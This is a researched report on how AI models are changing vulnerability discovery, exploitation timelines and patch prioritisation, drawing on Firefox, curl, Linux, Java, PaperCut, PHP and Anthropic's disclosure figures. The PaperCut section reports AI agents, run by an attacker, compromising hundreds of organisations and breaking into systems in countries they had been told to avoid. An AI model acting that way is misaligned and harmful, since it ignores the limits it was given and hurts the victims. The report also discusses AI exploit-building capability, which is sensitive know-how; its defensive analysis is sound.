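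These finds came on top of Mozilla's own audits, which were still using frontier models to look for flaws, according to Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*. What the 81 flaws imply depends on when they entered the code. If all of them were there in April, the audit behind Firefox 150 found at most 180 of 261 high-severity flaws, or 69%, and the later scans missed the other 81 too. If developers added most of them after April, Holley could still be right, but Firefox would be gaining serious flaws quickly. Mozilla could find out by tracing each flaw through the browser's history, as Ozment and Schechter did for OpenBSD.

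Firefox's CVE counts can't be used to answer this question because Mozilla has changed how it reports flaws. It used to group flaws that its own staff had found, so three CVEs in Firefox 150 covered 316 bugs. It now publishes a separate advisory for each bug, which would raise the count even if the number of flaws stayed the same. However, 何 (2026), in *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*, reports that security fixes now take 27% of the Firefox team's engineering effort, up from about 10% a year earlier.

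### curl

The record for curl looks very different. The program has about 176,000 lines of C code, and Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) estimates that it runs in more than 20 billion installations. It had already gone through years of fuzzing and several paid audits. In the eight to ten months before May 2026, its developers also used AI tools from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI. Those tools prompted 200 to 300 fixes, probably including a dozen or more for vulnerabilities.

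| Audit | Vulnerabilities reported | Confirmed by curl's maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos, 6 May 2026 | 5 | 1, low severity |
| Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security, by 24 August | none | none |
| AISLE, late August | 29 | 6 within days, all low severity |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, 5 November | 45 | 5, all low severity |

Stenberg had expected a long list of findings from Mythos in May, but it made only five claims. Three described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and one was an ordinary bug. He concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing" and saw no sign that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools. But he also pointed out that the earlier tools had more bugs to find, and easier ones. A fourth audit can be excellent and still find little, so the May result can't show that Mythos was no better than the earlier tools.

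The August results are more revealing. On 24 August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos reported no further flaws and that Codex Security's list was empty. AISLE then ran its system on the code, and by the next day Stenberg had counted 29 reports from it. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, attributes the result to AISLE's specialised system and argues that such systems can outperform those of the leading AI companies. AISLE sells audits, so it benefits from this argument, but Stenberg had published the empty results before AISLE's search, and curl's maintainers decided which reports counted. Greg Kroah-Hartman, the Linux kernel maintainer, said he was seeing the same pattern there.

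The six flaws were minor, but they show that curl still had flaws when two leading AI systems reported none. They also show that a better search can find more without a new generation of model.

In November, curl joined OSS Scanner, a free service in which Anthropic audits open-source projects. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) says he doesn't think Anthropic discloses which model the service uses, but *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (Gooding, 2026) reports that it uses Mythos and other Claude models. The service reported 45 vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and the rest low. By 18 November, the maintainers had confirmed five, all as low severity, and had classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The remaining report was completely wrong, and its proposed fix would have created the flaw it warned about. These verdicts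 supersede VulnCheck's interim count of the first 34 reports to become public, which listed 19 as rejected, six as confirmed and nine as undecided.

Of the 45 reports, 41 pointed to a real defect, but only one in nine pointed to a vulnerability. That fits *ignore the slop* (2026), where Stenberg had written in October that AI-assisted reports were typically accurate. The share confirmed as vulnerabilities would have been higher under curl's old rules, because the project had begun to reject unlikely problems that it once counted as low-severity vulnerabilities.

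Repeated audits of curl still produce results. In October, Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) described an "avalanche" of reports and predicted no decrease for several months. But none of the confirmed flaws in the table was above low severity. This is only a modest sign that the dangerous flaws are running out, because most reports to curl have always been minor, with over 90% in recent years falling below high severity. Stenberg has also seen AI tools report only new examples of familiar kinds of vulnerability in curl, and no new kinds, which matches Holley's experience.

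The contrast with Firefox may come more from the programs than from the models. A browser runs untrusted code from every website its user visits, and its parts interact in many ways. curl is small and mostly transfers data, and its developers have rewritten the average line about four times.

### Linux and the wider record

Linux developers are making so many AI-prompted fixes that Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, has said he may stop mentioning them. On 8 November he released a test version of Linux 7.4. The one before it was the largest first test version in the kernel's history, although automated code changes accounted for much of its size. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026) quotes him as saying that the tide "may" be starting to turn.

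Torvalds's evidence came from BPF, the part of the kernel that runs small programs supplied by users. Its maintainer had told him that developers there were now fixing bugs faster than new reports arrived. Torvalds thought most other areas had not reached that point. His remark is encouraging about repair, but it doesn't show that discovery has peaked, even in BPF. If 50 reports arrive each week and developers fix 60 bugs, the backlog of known bugs shrinks by ten a week, however many undiscovered flaws remain.

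Public records give some idea of whether audits are finding older flaws. Lbath and colleagues studied software whose release dates show when a flaw appeared, including Linux and Windows. From July to October 2026, people reported critical or high-severity flaws at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025. Most of this increase followed the general rise in reports, but old flaws also grew by six to nine percentage points as a share of all dated flaws. Searchers are therefore finding more of what earlier audits missed, as well as more flaws overall. Lbath and colleagues saw no sign that old flaws were running out. Their result is most reliable for the Linux kernel, because the age of a flaw is known for only 2 to 3% of records elsewhere.

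Some of the increase must come from more people searching. From the first ten months of 2025 to the same months of 2026, the number of finders credited in CVE records grew 2.6 times, but the number of records that named a finder grew only 2.1 times, so the number of credited records per finder fell by about a fifth. First-time finders received 70% of the credits in 2026, which suggests that AI has made it much easier to start looking. Attackers could benefit from that as easily as defenders, but it is a different effect from stronger models finding flaws that weaker ones can't.

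### Java

On 17 November 2026, the software company Oracle fixed a flaw in Java, a programming language that about 90% of the 500 largest US companies use. Greig (2026) reports in *CISA warns of ‘Java4Shell,’ an AI-found Java bug* that the flaw could let an attacker take over some servers without a password. Oracle gave it a severity score of 8.1 out of 10, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA urged organisations to patch immediately. The security company Calif said that one of its researchers had found the flaw in an hour and built a first working exploit in two more, spending less than $200 on AI. No single exploit works on every affected product, because each may need different steps.

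Calif used GPT-6 Cyber, according to TechSpot's *AI is now finding bugs in the code that runs banks* (2026). Calif told Oracle about the flaw in October, before OpenAI announced the model, so it presumably had early access. The same month, researchers using models from OpenAI and Google found two flaws in PHP that had gone unnoticed for more than ten years.

The case shows how cheaply a serious flaw in important software can now be found, though Calif's figure covers one successful search by an expert and leaves out any that failed. The case is weaker evidence that a stronger model was necessary, because it doesn't show that an earlier model had searched the same code and missed the flaw. The audits of Firefox and curl are more useful for comparing stronger models with earlier ones, even though their most recent findings drew less attention.

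### Whether cheaper models can match Mythos

Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AISLE argued that much cheaper models could find the same flaws. It gave eight models the relevant pieces of code for two of Anthropic's published examples, with hints about what might be wrong. All eight recognised a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. Only one fully identified the much subtler 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD.

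Semgrep, a company that makes code-scanning tools, gave models less help. It told several commercial and open models which files to search but not what to look for, and none found either flaw. Most still failed when told which function contained the flaw. Provos's later success with the OpenBSD flaw falls between these results, because he gave ordinary commercial models some help.

These tests are consistent with each other. Recognising a flaw in a few lines of code is much easier than finding it among thousands of files. A person, or software that narrows the search, can do some of the work that a strong model would otherwise do. AISLE's results on curl suggest that such software can be very effective. Semgrep's test suggests that a cheap model without it would not have replaced Mythos Preview in April.

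The number of attempts matters as well. If a model has a chance p of finding a particular flaw in one run, its chance of finding it at least once in n independent runs is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

Suppose, for illustration, that a strong model has a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw in each run and a cheap model has a 0.5% chance. The strong model needs about 60 runs for a 95% chance of finding it, and the cheap one needs about 600. If the cheap model costs less than a tenth as much per run, using it is less expensive overall, before counting the cost of checking its extra false reports. But if the cheap model has no chance of finding the flaw, more runs won't help. The dispute is therefore partly about whether cheap models are unlikely to find the flaws they miss or unable to find them, and the answer can differ from flaw to flaw.

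The gap was clearer for exploits. Opus 4.6 turned only two of its Firefox flaws into exploits, after several hundred attempts that cost about $4,000, and those worked only on a test system without some of the browser's usual protections. OpenAI later ran two of its models in a single harness on known Linux vulnerabilities. GPT-6 Cyber built exploits for 948 of them and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol for 166. InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) reports that OpenAI passed 304 critical results to Linux developers with suggested fixes. Because both models used the same harness, this test compares models more fairly than the two Firefox audits do, but it measures their ability to exploit flaws that somebody had already found.

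Cheaper models have since caught up with Mythos Preview on at least one test of this skill. Lbath and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model released in August, built complete exploits for browser flaws in 12% of 410 attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded in 14%, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, reported flaws in a company's code in October, and 94.5% of its reports proved correct. The model therefore raises few false alarms, but that figure doesn't measure how many flaws it misses.

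### Estimating the flaws that every audit missed

Geer's frog-counting method, capture-recapture, estimates how many flaws a program has from the overlap between two independent audits. Suppose one audit finds 100 flaws and another finds 80, with 40 in common. The second audit found 40 of the first one's 100 flaws, so it appears to find about 40% of the flaws present. If its 80 flaws are 40% of the total, the program has 200. The two audits found 140 different flaws between them, so 60 should remain.

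As in the earlier toy program, the estimate leaves out any flaws that neither auditor could find. If this program had another 100 of those, the owner would expect 60 undiscovered flaws when there were actually 160. The estimate is also too low if both auditors tend to find the same easy flaws first. If they had 60 flaws in common for this reason, the estimated total would fall to 133.

Language models are likely to make both errors. Developers train them on much of the same public code and many of the same descriptions of past flaws, so models from different companies may make similar mistakes. Human auditors and fuzzers probably miss different flaws than models do, so comparing a model with one of them should give a better estimate than comparing two models. The estimate can also be too high if two auditors concentrate on different parts of a program, because they will find few of the same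 flaws.

The same caution applies to duplicate reports. VulnCheck found that the number of Anthropic's findings marked as duplicates rose from two on 8 September 2026 to 1,670 on 2 November. Searchers may be running out of flaws, since people who draw from a shrinking pool find the same ones more often. But duplicates would also rise if more people ran similar models over the same code, even if many flaws remained that those models couldn't find. VulnCheck's simpler explanation is that other people have more time to find and fix a flaw when a report waits in a queue. The timing of Anthropic's checks of its list may also partly explain why the jump was so sudden.

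Duplicate reports are still useful evidence about attackers. Stenberg thought other people would probably have found and reported the same problems if curl had not asked Anthropic for its November audit. If most serious flaws now have several finders within weeks, RAND's rediscovery rate is far too low for those flaws, whether or not many harder ones remain.

Capture-recapture needs two audits to find some of the same flaws, which most real audits can't do because developers fix what the first one finds before the second begins. This is like removing the marked frogs from the pond before the second catch. The 271 flaws from April and the 81 from November therefore have no overlap to measure, and the total number of flaws in Firefox remains unknown.

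### What a controlled test would need

A fair test would have every model search the same frozen copy of a program, with the flaws that earlier models found left in. Developers could still fix the version that people use. Newer models might have an unfair advantage if their training data included those fixes. To avoid this, the testers could use private code, or audit a new release with all the models before anyone published its flaws.

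Each model would also need the same budget and the same access to tools. For a defender, it is probably most useful to measure the budget in money, because a cheaper model can make more attempts for the same sum. Choosing a fair harness is harder, since one tuned for an older model may limit a newer one. Testers could run each model once in a common harness and once in the best one available for it, which would help separate the model's contribution from that of its tools.

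The older model should also get a second full search. In the earlier toy model, where flaws varied in difficulty, a fifth audit by the older AI model would have found about one flaw, while the new one found 161. Without that extra search, nobody could tell how much of the new model's success came simply from looking again. The searches would also need several repeats, because two runs of the same model can find different flaws.

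People with no stake in the result should then confirm the findings without knowing which model made them. This check matters because Anthropic's service classified all 45 reports to curl as vulnerabilities, while the maintainers agreed about only five. Reviewers would also need to merge duplicates, apply one standard of severity and record when each flaw entered the code. DARPA's contest met some of these conditions, but most of its planted flaws resembled past ones, so it could not test whether a stronger model finds kinds of flaws that nobody has thought to look for.

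Mozilla is well placed to run such a test. Its engineers can already swap one model for another in the same harness, have years of experience judging reports, and could use Firefox's history to date each flaw. Mozilla works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, which is a reason to have outsiders check the results.

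## How soon flaws are attacked, and which to patch first

An owner with several patches to install has to decide which to install first and how long the rest can wait. That depends on how soon attackers will use each flaw. Published estimates range from a week before the patch exists to 80 days after the flaw becomes public, largely because they measure different things.

### What the averages measure

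The best-known series comes from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. It gives the mean time between the release of a patch and the first known attack on the flaw.

| Period | Mean time to exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 63 days |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days |
| 2021–2022 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 (estimate) | −7 days |

Most of the values up to 2023 come from SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant*, and the 44-day figure comes from SoS-VO's *Time-To-Exploit*. The last two values come from Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026). In Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) takes the latest figure to mean that attackers routinely use flaws before a patch exists.

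The mean can be negative even when owners usually have time to act. Suppose attackers use ten flaws in a year, four of them 40 days before the patch and six 15 days after it. The mean is −7 days, yet owners had 15 days to patch most of the flaws. If only two of the ten had been zero-days, the mean would have been +4 days. A larger share of zero-days can therefore lower the mean by 11 days even if attackers get no faster at using patched flaws. In 2023, zero-days made up more of the total and attacks on patched flaws also came sooner, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*.

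The average hides important differences in the 2023 data. Of 138 exploited flaws, 97 were zero-days. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* (2024) reports that attackers used 12% of the other 41 within a day of the patch, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. Installing every patch within a week would have prevented the first known attack from succeeding on 29 of those 41 flaws, but on none of the 97 zero-days, which were attacked before a patch was available.

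Even with a zero-day, though, more attacks usually follow the first. In July 2025 at least two groups were attacking Microsoft's SharePoint through the ToolShell flaws before patches shipped, and Help Net Security reports that three more started afterwards. Mandiant's average counts only the first attack on each flaw, so it is a poor measure of the risk to an owner who hasn't been attacked yet.

The average also leaves out most flaws, because attackers never used them. It can't yet include late attacks on recent flaws. A flaw that became public in late 2025 may first be attacked in 2028, and the average for 2025 will rise if there are enough such attacks.

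Late detection, by contrast, probably makes the recorded times longer than the true ones, because investigators often learn of an attack long after it happened or can date it only to a month or a quarter. As detection improves, the recorded times will shrink even if attackers don't speed up. CPO Magazine raises this possibility for the 2023 figures, but notes that Mandiant also has specific evidence of attackers hurrying to beat the usual patching cycles.

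VulnCheck starts its clock when the CVE is published, and groups flaws by when someone first saw an attack. This brings in old flaws that attackers have only just taken up. Garrity reports that the median delay fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. The full spread is more informative:

| First known attack, counted from publication of the CVE | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
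|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 256 | 116 |
| 1 to 31 days later | 80 | 75 |
| 32 to 365 days later | 228 | 156 |
| 1 to 2 years later | 92 | 56 |
| 2 to 4 years later | 117 | 37 |
| More than 4 years later | 111 | 55 |
| All flaws | 884 | 495 |

The share attacked by the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%. It had been 23.6% in 2024, according to *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026), so this rise and fall doesn't fit the steady collapse in Mandiant's series. The second row is more worrying, because in six months attackers first used 75 flaws between one and 31 days after publication, almost as many as in the whole of 2025. These are the attacks that quick patching has the best chance of preventing. The sceptics' flat total of about 200 flaws attacked within 31 days hides the change, because it combines attacks before and after publication. Six months is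 a short period, and late evidence may still move flaws from one row to another.

Rapid7 uses a third measure, the time until a flaw enters CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws. According to Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic*, the median fell from 8.5 days to 5 and the mean from 61 days to 28.5. The mean is much higher than the median because a minority of flaws took very long to enter the catalogue. Rapid7's median is far below VulnCheck's 80 days because the two companies count different flaws. All three companies sell help against attacks, and none of their figures gives the likelihood that a particular system will be attacked by a particular day.

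### PaperCut and PHP

On 27 August 2026, the maker of PaperCut, a program that manages printing in schools and offices, published an advisory about flaws in the versions that customers run on their own servers. Four days later, an attacker who probably speaks Russian started working on those flaws. GreyNoise (2026), a company that sells data on attack traffic, had been watching one of the attacker's servers since July and reconstructed the timeline.

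| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 August | PaperCut publishes its advisory |
| 31 August, 14:44 | The attacker begins work |
| 31 August, 18:39 | First break-in at a real organisation |
| 1 September, 08:30 | Mass campaign begins, with 11 organisations compromised in 26 seconds |
| 1 September, 09:30 | 78 organisations compromised in the campaign's first hour |
| 2 September, 15:45 | Last break-in of the campaign, bringing the total to at least 440 systems |

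The systems belonged to 395 identified organisations in 48 countries, and almost half of them were in education. The attacker ran hundreds of AI agents in a coding tool made by OpenAI. The agents used a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. It was not a frontier model by the standards of August 2026, but it didn't have to discover any flaws because they were already public.

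By Mandiant's measure, the time to exploit was four days, but most of that time passed before the attacker began. The attacker then went from an empty workspace to a first victim in under four hours. Owners who feel safe because attacks come several days after a patch are relying on attackers to start late, and an attacker who watches for new advisories can start sooner.

GreyNoise saw the attacker gain full control of the network at only 12 of the 395 organisations, partly because the attacker had not yet followed up on many of the others when the observations ended. A web firewall stopped the attack in at least one case. The agents broke into systems in several countries that the attacker had told them to avoid.

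PHP runs on an estimated 70% of websites, and on 21 October 2026 its developers shipped emergency fixes for two critical flaws, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word had leaked early, and attackers were trying to use one of the flaws before the embargo ended. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation.

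A ranking by time to exploit would put PHP ahead of PaperCut, because attempts on PHP started before the fix. But PaperCut had hundreds of victims within a week of its advisory, while PHP had no known wave of victims in the five days after its fix. The alarm over the PHP flaws may have helped, because site owners knew about them and some took precautions at once. The attack may also have been harder to carry out reliably on real sites. It isn't clear from the public record which mattered more.

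The PaperCut campaign adds at most two entries to any count of exploited flaws, however many organisations it reached.

In both cases attackers learned of the flaws from the work of fixing them. An advisory has to name the product, the affected versions and how serious the flaw is, so that owners know they need to act. Together with the patch, it spares attackers a search that might have found nothing. An owner who delays installing the patch may therefore be in more danger after its release than before. CISA warns that AI may further shorten the time between a patch and the first attack.

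### Four ways to rank patches

No large organisation can install every patch at once, so each needs a rule for choosing. The oldest rule in wide use is to go by severity score. CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates a flaw from 0 to 10 by how an attacker could reach it, how hard it is to exploit and how much harm would follow. A score of 7 or above is high, and 9 or above is critical. The basic score is usually available soon after a flaw becomes public and doesn't depend on anyone having been attacked. A rule of "patch critical flaws first" gave the right answer for the PHP flaws on the first day.

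The score doesn't measure how likely an attack is, and it can differ between versions of the scoring system. A PHP flaw from May 2026 scores 6.3 (medium) under version 4.0 and 9.8 (critical) under version 3, according to *CVE-2026-7261*, an entry in the database of INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. An organisation that patches only high and critical flaws would treat this one as urgent only if it used the version 3 score.

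The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is meant to supply the missing likelihood. It is a statistical model, trained on records of past attacks, that estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Most scores are very low. GCVE's *CVE-2025-6491* (2025), a public database entry for another PHP flaw, shows a probability of 1.1% on 11 November 2026, which was still higher than the scores of about two-thirds of all flaws.

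FIRST, the association of incident-response teams that maintains both CVSS and EPSS, compared them using attacks from October 2023. Scaled to 10,000 published flaws, of which attackers tried to use about 276 that month, its results were:

| Rule | Flaws to patch | Attacked flaws among them | Attacked flaws missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7 or more | 5,740 | 227 | 49 |
| EPSS of 10% or more | 270 | 174 | 102 |

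With EPSS, an owner does about a twentieth of the work and still covers most of the attacked flaws, but misses twice as many of them. That might be a reasonable trade for an office with a small IT staff but not for a bank that can patch more. The comparison also counts every missed flaw equally, whether a spy used it once or thousands of criminals used it.

A third approach is to patch whatever is in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. False alarms are rare, because attackers have already used the flaws it lists, but it omits many exploited flaws. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 newly exploited flaws against its decoy machines, and Garrity found only 12 of them in the catalogue. The comparison suits VulnCheck's business, but the company observed the attacks directly.

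The fourth approach is a decision tree called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which came out of Carnegie Mellon University in 2019. The owner answers a few questions, and the answers lead to an action, such as "patch now" or "wait for the next update", rather than a point total. CISA publishes its own answers to some of the questions for each CVE. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-6735* (2026) lists CISA's answers for a PHP flaw of May 2026: no known exploitation, no way to automate an attack, and partial control for a successful attacker. An owner can see from these answers why the flaw may wait, which is harder to see from a score of 6.3 or a probability of 1.1%.

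SSVC has the least evidence behind it of the four, and the argument for it is mostly that its questions are sensible. It recommends an action rather than making a prediction, and the right action differs between owners, so nobody can calculate a hit rate for it as FIRST did for two of the others.

Cheap exploits would weaken each rule differently. CVSS gives a lower score to flaws that are awkward to exploit, and that score will be too low if a model can do the awkward work for a few hundred dollars. EPSS is trained on data from a period when attackers ignored programs with few users. If attackers start targeting those programs, EPSS will underrate their flaws until it has been trained on enough of the new attacks. One of its inputs is whether anyone has published exploit code, and unreliable AI-written exploits make that a noisier signal.

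KEV depends most on attackers being slow, because somebody has to suffer an attack, notice it and report it before the flaw can be listed as a warning to others. That works when an exploit spreads over months, but the PaperCut attacker went from one victim to 395 in two days, and Rapid7's median time for a flaw to reach the catalogue is five days.

SSVC can use evidence that exists before the first attack, so it should hold up better. But its question about whether an attack can be automated will sort flaws less well as more attacks become automatic, and will hardly sort them at all if the answer is nearly always yes. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, already tells providers to assume that attackers can automate any exploit unless there is evidence that they can't.

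### The deadlines now in force

The US government has moved from severity scores to a decision tree. A 2019 directive gave civilian agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws on systems reachable from the internet and 30 days to fix high-severity ones. A 2021 directive added deadlines for flaws in the KEV catalogue. On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which combines the two.

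CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) now bases the deadline for each flaw on four things: whether the affected system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in KEV, whether an attacker can automate every step of the attack, and whether a successful attack gives partial or total control. CISA publishes the last three for every CVE, so agencies only have to work out their own exposure. The directive doesn't cover national security systems.

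Deadlines run from 3 to 60 days, and the least urgent flaws can wait for the system's next major upgrade, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. For some flaws, the agency must also check whether an attacker got in before it installed the patch. That check is sensible given the negative numbers in Mandiant's series, because installing a patch doesn't remove an intruder.

Agencies must start meeting the deadlines by 7 December 2026. FedRAMP applies matching rules to cloud providers from the same day. Providers that agree to a corrective plan have a grace period until 7 March 2027. After that, FedRAMP will revoke the certification of any provider that still doesn't comply. It had planned to make the rules mandatory in June 2027.

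Patching within three days of the advisory would have been just fast enough for PaperCut, whose first known victim was attacked on the fourth day. But the directive's three-day deadline applies to flaws that attackers can exploit automatically and that are already in KEV, and a flaw enters KEV only after an attack. Even if CISA had listed the PaperCut flaws on the day of the first break-in, the deadline would have been 3 September, a day after the campaign's last break-in.

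Most organisations are much slower than that. CyberScoop (2026) quotes CISA officials Chris Butera and Jonathan Spring, who cite Verizon's finding that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in KEV in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix was 43 days, about 14 times the shortest federal deadline. The officials recommend that organisations "patch smarter, not harder", and the directive lets agencies postpone low-risk work so they can fix urgent flaws first. Spring has a stake in the method because he helped design SSVC before he joined CISA.

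### When waiting is worth it

A patch can break the system it is supposed to protect, so installing it immediately is not always best. In *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (2002), Beattie, Arnold and colleagues weighed this risk against the risk of attack. Waiting longer raises the risk of attack but lowers the risk of installing a faulty patch, because other people install it first and prompt the maker to fix the problems they find. From the histories of real patches, the researchers concluded that 10 days and 30 days after release were good times to install.

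The following simplified version of their trade-off uses invented numbers. Let B be the expected cost of installing the patch on the day of release, τ the number of days that sets how quickly the danger of a bad patch fades, and A the expected cost of attacks for each day of waiting. An owner who installs the patch on day t should expect to lose

B × e<sup>−t/τ</sup> + A × t

This is smallest when

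t = τ × ln(B / (τ × A))

or on day 0 if the formula gives a negative number. Suppose a new patch has an 8% chance of causing a failure that would cost $50,000, so B is $4,000, and τ is five days. A successful attack would cost $500,000 and has a 0.02% chance of happening on any given day, so A is $100. The best day is then 5 × ln 8, or a little after day 10, much as Beattie and colleagues advised. If the daily chance of attack rises to 0.1%, the best day is between day 2 and day 3. At 0.16% or more, the owner should install the patch at once.

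The result depends heavily on the chance of attack, the number AI is most likely to change. Waiting ten days was sound advice when skilled people needed weeks to build an exploit. For PaperCut, it would have meant installing the patch after the attack campaign had ended. The formula also assumes that the danger is the same every day, but an owner may face no attacks for four days and then a very large one.

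An owner who is worried about a bad patch can also lower A while testing it, for example by taking a server off the internet for a few days. CISA's directive allows for this, since an agency's deadline can change once a system is no longer exposed.

### A moderate flaw that should come first

All four rules judge the flaw and, in SSVC's case, some of its surroundings. None of them, at least as CISA applies them, asks how long the repair will take. For small daily risks, the expected loss from a flaw is roughly

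daily chance of a successful attack × days until the fix is in place × cost of an attack

The middle term is the exposed time from the earlier formula, counted from the day attackers can find the flaw. In this invented example, a company has a severe flaw in its web browsers, which update themselves, and a moderate one in an industrial controller, which it can patch only when the plant next shuts down.

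| | Browsers | Controller |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS score | 9.8 | 6.5 |
| Daily chance of a successful attack | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| Days until the fix is in place | 2 | 400 |
| Chance of an attack before the fix | 1% | 8% |
| Expected loss, at $100,000 an attack | $1,000 | $8,000 |

The browsers are 25 times as likely as the controller to be attacked on any given day, and a ranking by CVSS or EPSS would put them first. But over the whole period, the controller is eight times as large a problem. Under the directive's four questions, patching the controller might even be left until the next major upgrade if it isn't publicly exposed and nobody has yet attacked the flaw.

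Comparing how much each action would save makes the case for putting the controller first even stronger. Installing the browser update in one day instead of two would save $500. Moving the plant's shutdown from day 400 to day 100 would save $6,000. Blocking most outside connections to the controller, which would cut the daily chance of attack to a tenth, would save $7,200 without changing when the controller is patched.

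The order depends on the controller's daily chance of attack, set here at 0.02%, which nobody knows in practice. The browsers would come first only if that chance were below 0.0025%, or one in 40,000. That may well have been true of a little-known product on a closed network while exploits were expensive.

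## From a reported flaw to an installed fix

Before owners can choose which patches to install, somebody has to check that each suspected flaw is real, tell the maintainer and wait for a fix. Anthropic publishes running totals for these steps in its audits of open-source software, and the totals show at which step flaws are held up.

### Project Glasswing's open-source findings

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations its strongest security models. Anthropic also uses the models to search open-source projects. By 22 May 2026 it had searched more than 1,000 projects and found 23,019 suspected flaws, of which the model Mythos Preview rated 6,202 high or critical. People, mostly at outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed 90.6% as real, but only 62.4% (1,094) as high or critical. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high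 or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still within the usual 90-day window. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic has to search for those fixes and may miss some. Many maintainers were also overloaded, and some asked the company to slow down. Anthropic put the average time to patch a high or critical flaw at two weeks, but that average was taken in May and leaves out all the flaws that were still unpatched.

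Later figures help to test the first reason. The table covers flaws of all severities. The May figures come from Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and from SecurityWeek's *Anthropic*. The November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
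| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

More than half of the reports in both columns went to maintainers without outside review, often because the maintainers had asked for everything.

The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled, from 6% to 12%. But by November, the 90-day window had passed for every flaw reported by May. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, about 60% of the flaws reported by May would still have no known patch after more than five months. The true unpatched share may be somewhat lower, because some fixes were unannounced and Anthropic has since excluded some reports as duplicates. Still, the 90-day window explained only a small part of why so few flaws had a known patch.

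### VulnCheck's criticism and the replies

In its November review, VulnCheck compared the 37,966 findings with the 217 that Anthropic's public ledger marked as fixed, and called the result "a staggering failure". It added that Anthropic's findings grew by 11,813 between 8 September and 2 November, while its fixes grew by 15. Anthropic had not answered a request for comment when *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported the criticism on 11 November. Replies to the criticism come instead from Anthropic's own definitions and from *Glasswing* (2026), in which the German trade site KIberblick compared VulnCheck's figures with Anthropic's.

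The figure of 217 is too low. Anthropic's dashboard, which is separate from the ledger, counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a fix. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) describes the same mismatch in September, when the dashboard had 421 patches and the ledger 202. By the dashboard's count, maintainers patched another 208 flaws in the period for which VulnCheck reports 15. It isn't clear why the two records differ so much, but part of the reason may be that the ledger reveals a flaw's details only after its disclosure window closes.

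The 37,966 figure counts candidates, so it is too high for measuring what share of reported flaws maintainers have patched. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced, before anyone has checked it. Flaws that nobody has reported to maintainers shouldn't count against them. Maintainers have patched 12% of the flaws they know about, compared with the 0.6% that VulnCheck's two figures imply.

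VulnCheck also describes 7,349 findings as public. These are ledger entries, and most contain little more than a digital fingerprint that will later let outsiders check that Anthropic did not alter the details. An entry doesn't name the project until the disclosure window closes.

By Anthropic's definition, a duplicate in the ledger repeats another of Anthropic's own findings. The sudden rise in duplicates therefore doesn't show that outsiders are finding the same flaws, though VulnCheck assumes it does. In September, Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, which is better evidence. The duplicates did waste maintainers' time, because Anthropic had already sent many of them out. In October it said it had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports. After it removed duplicates and some withdrawn findings, the November total was 3,225.

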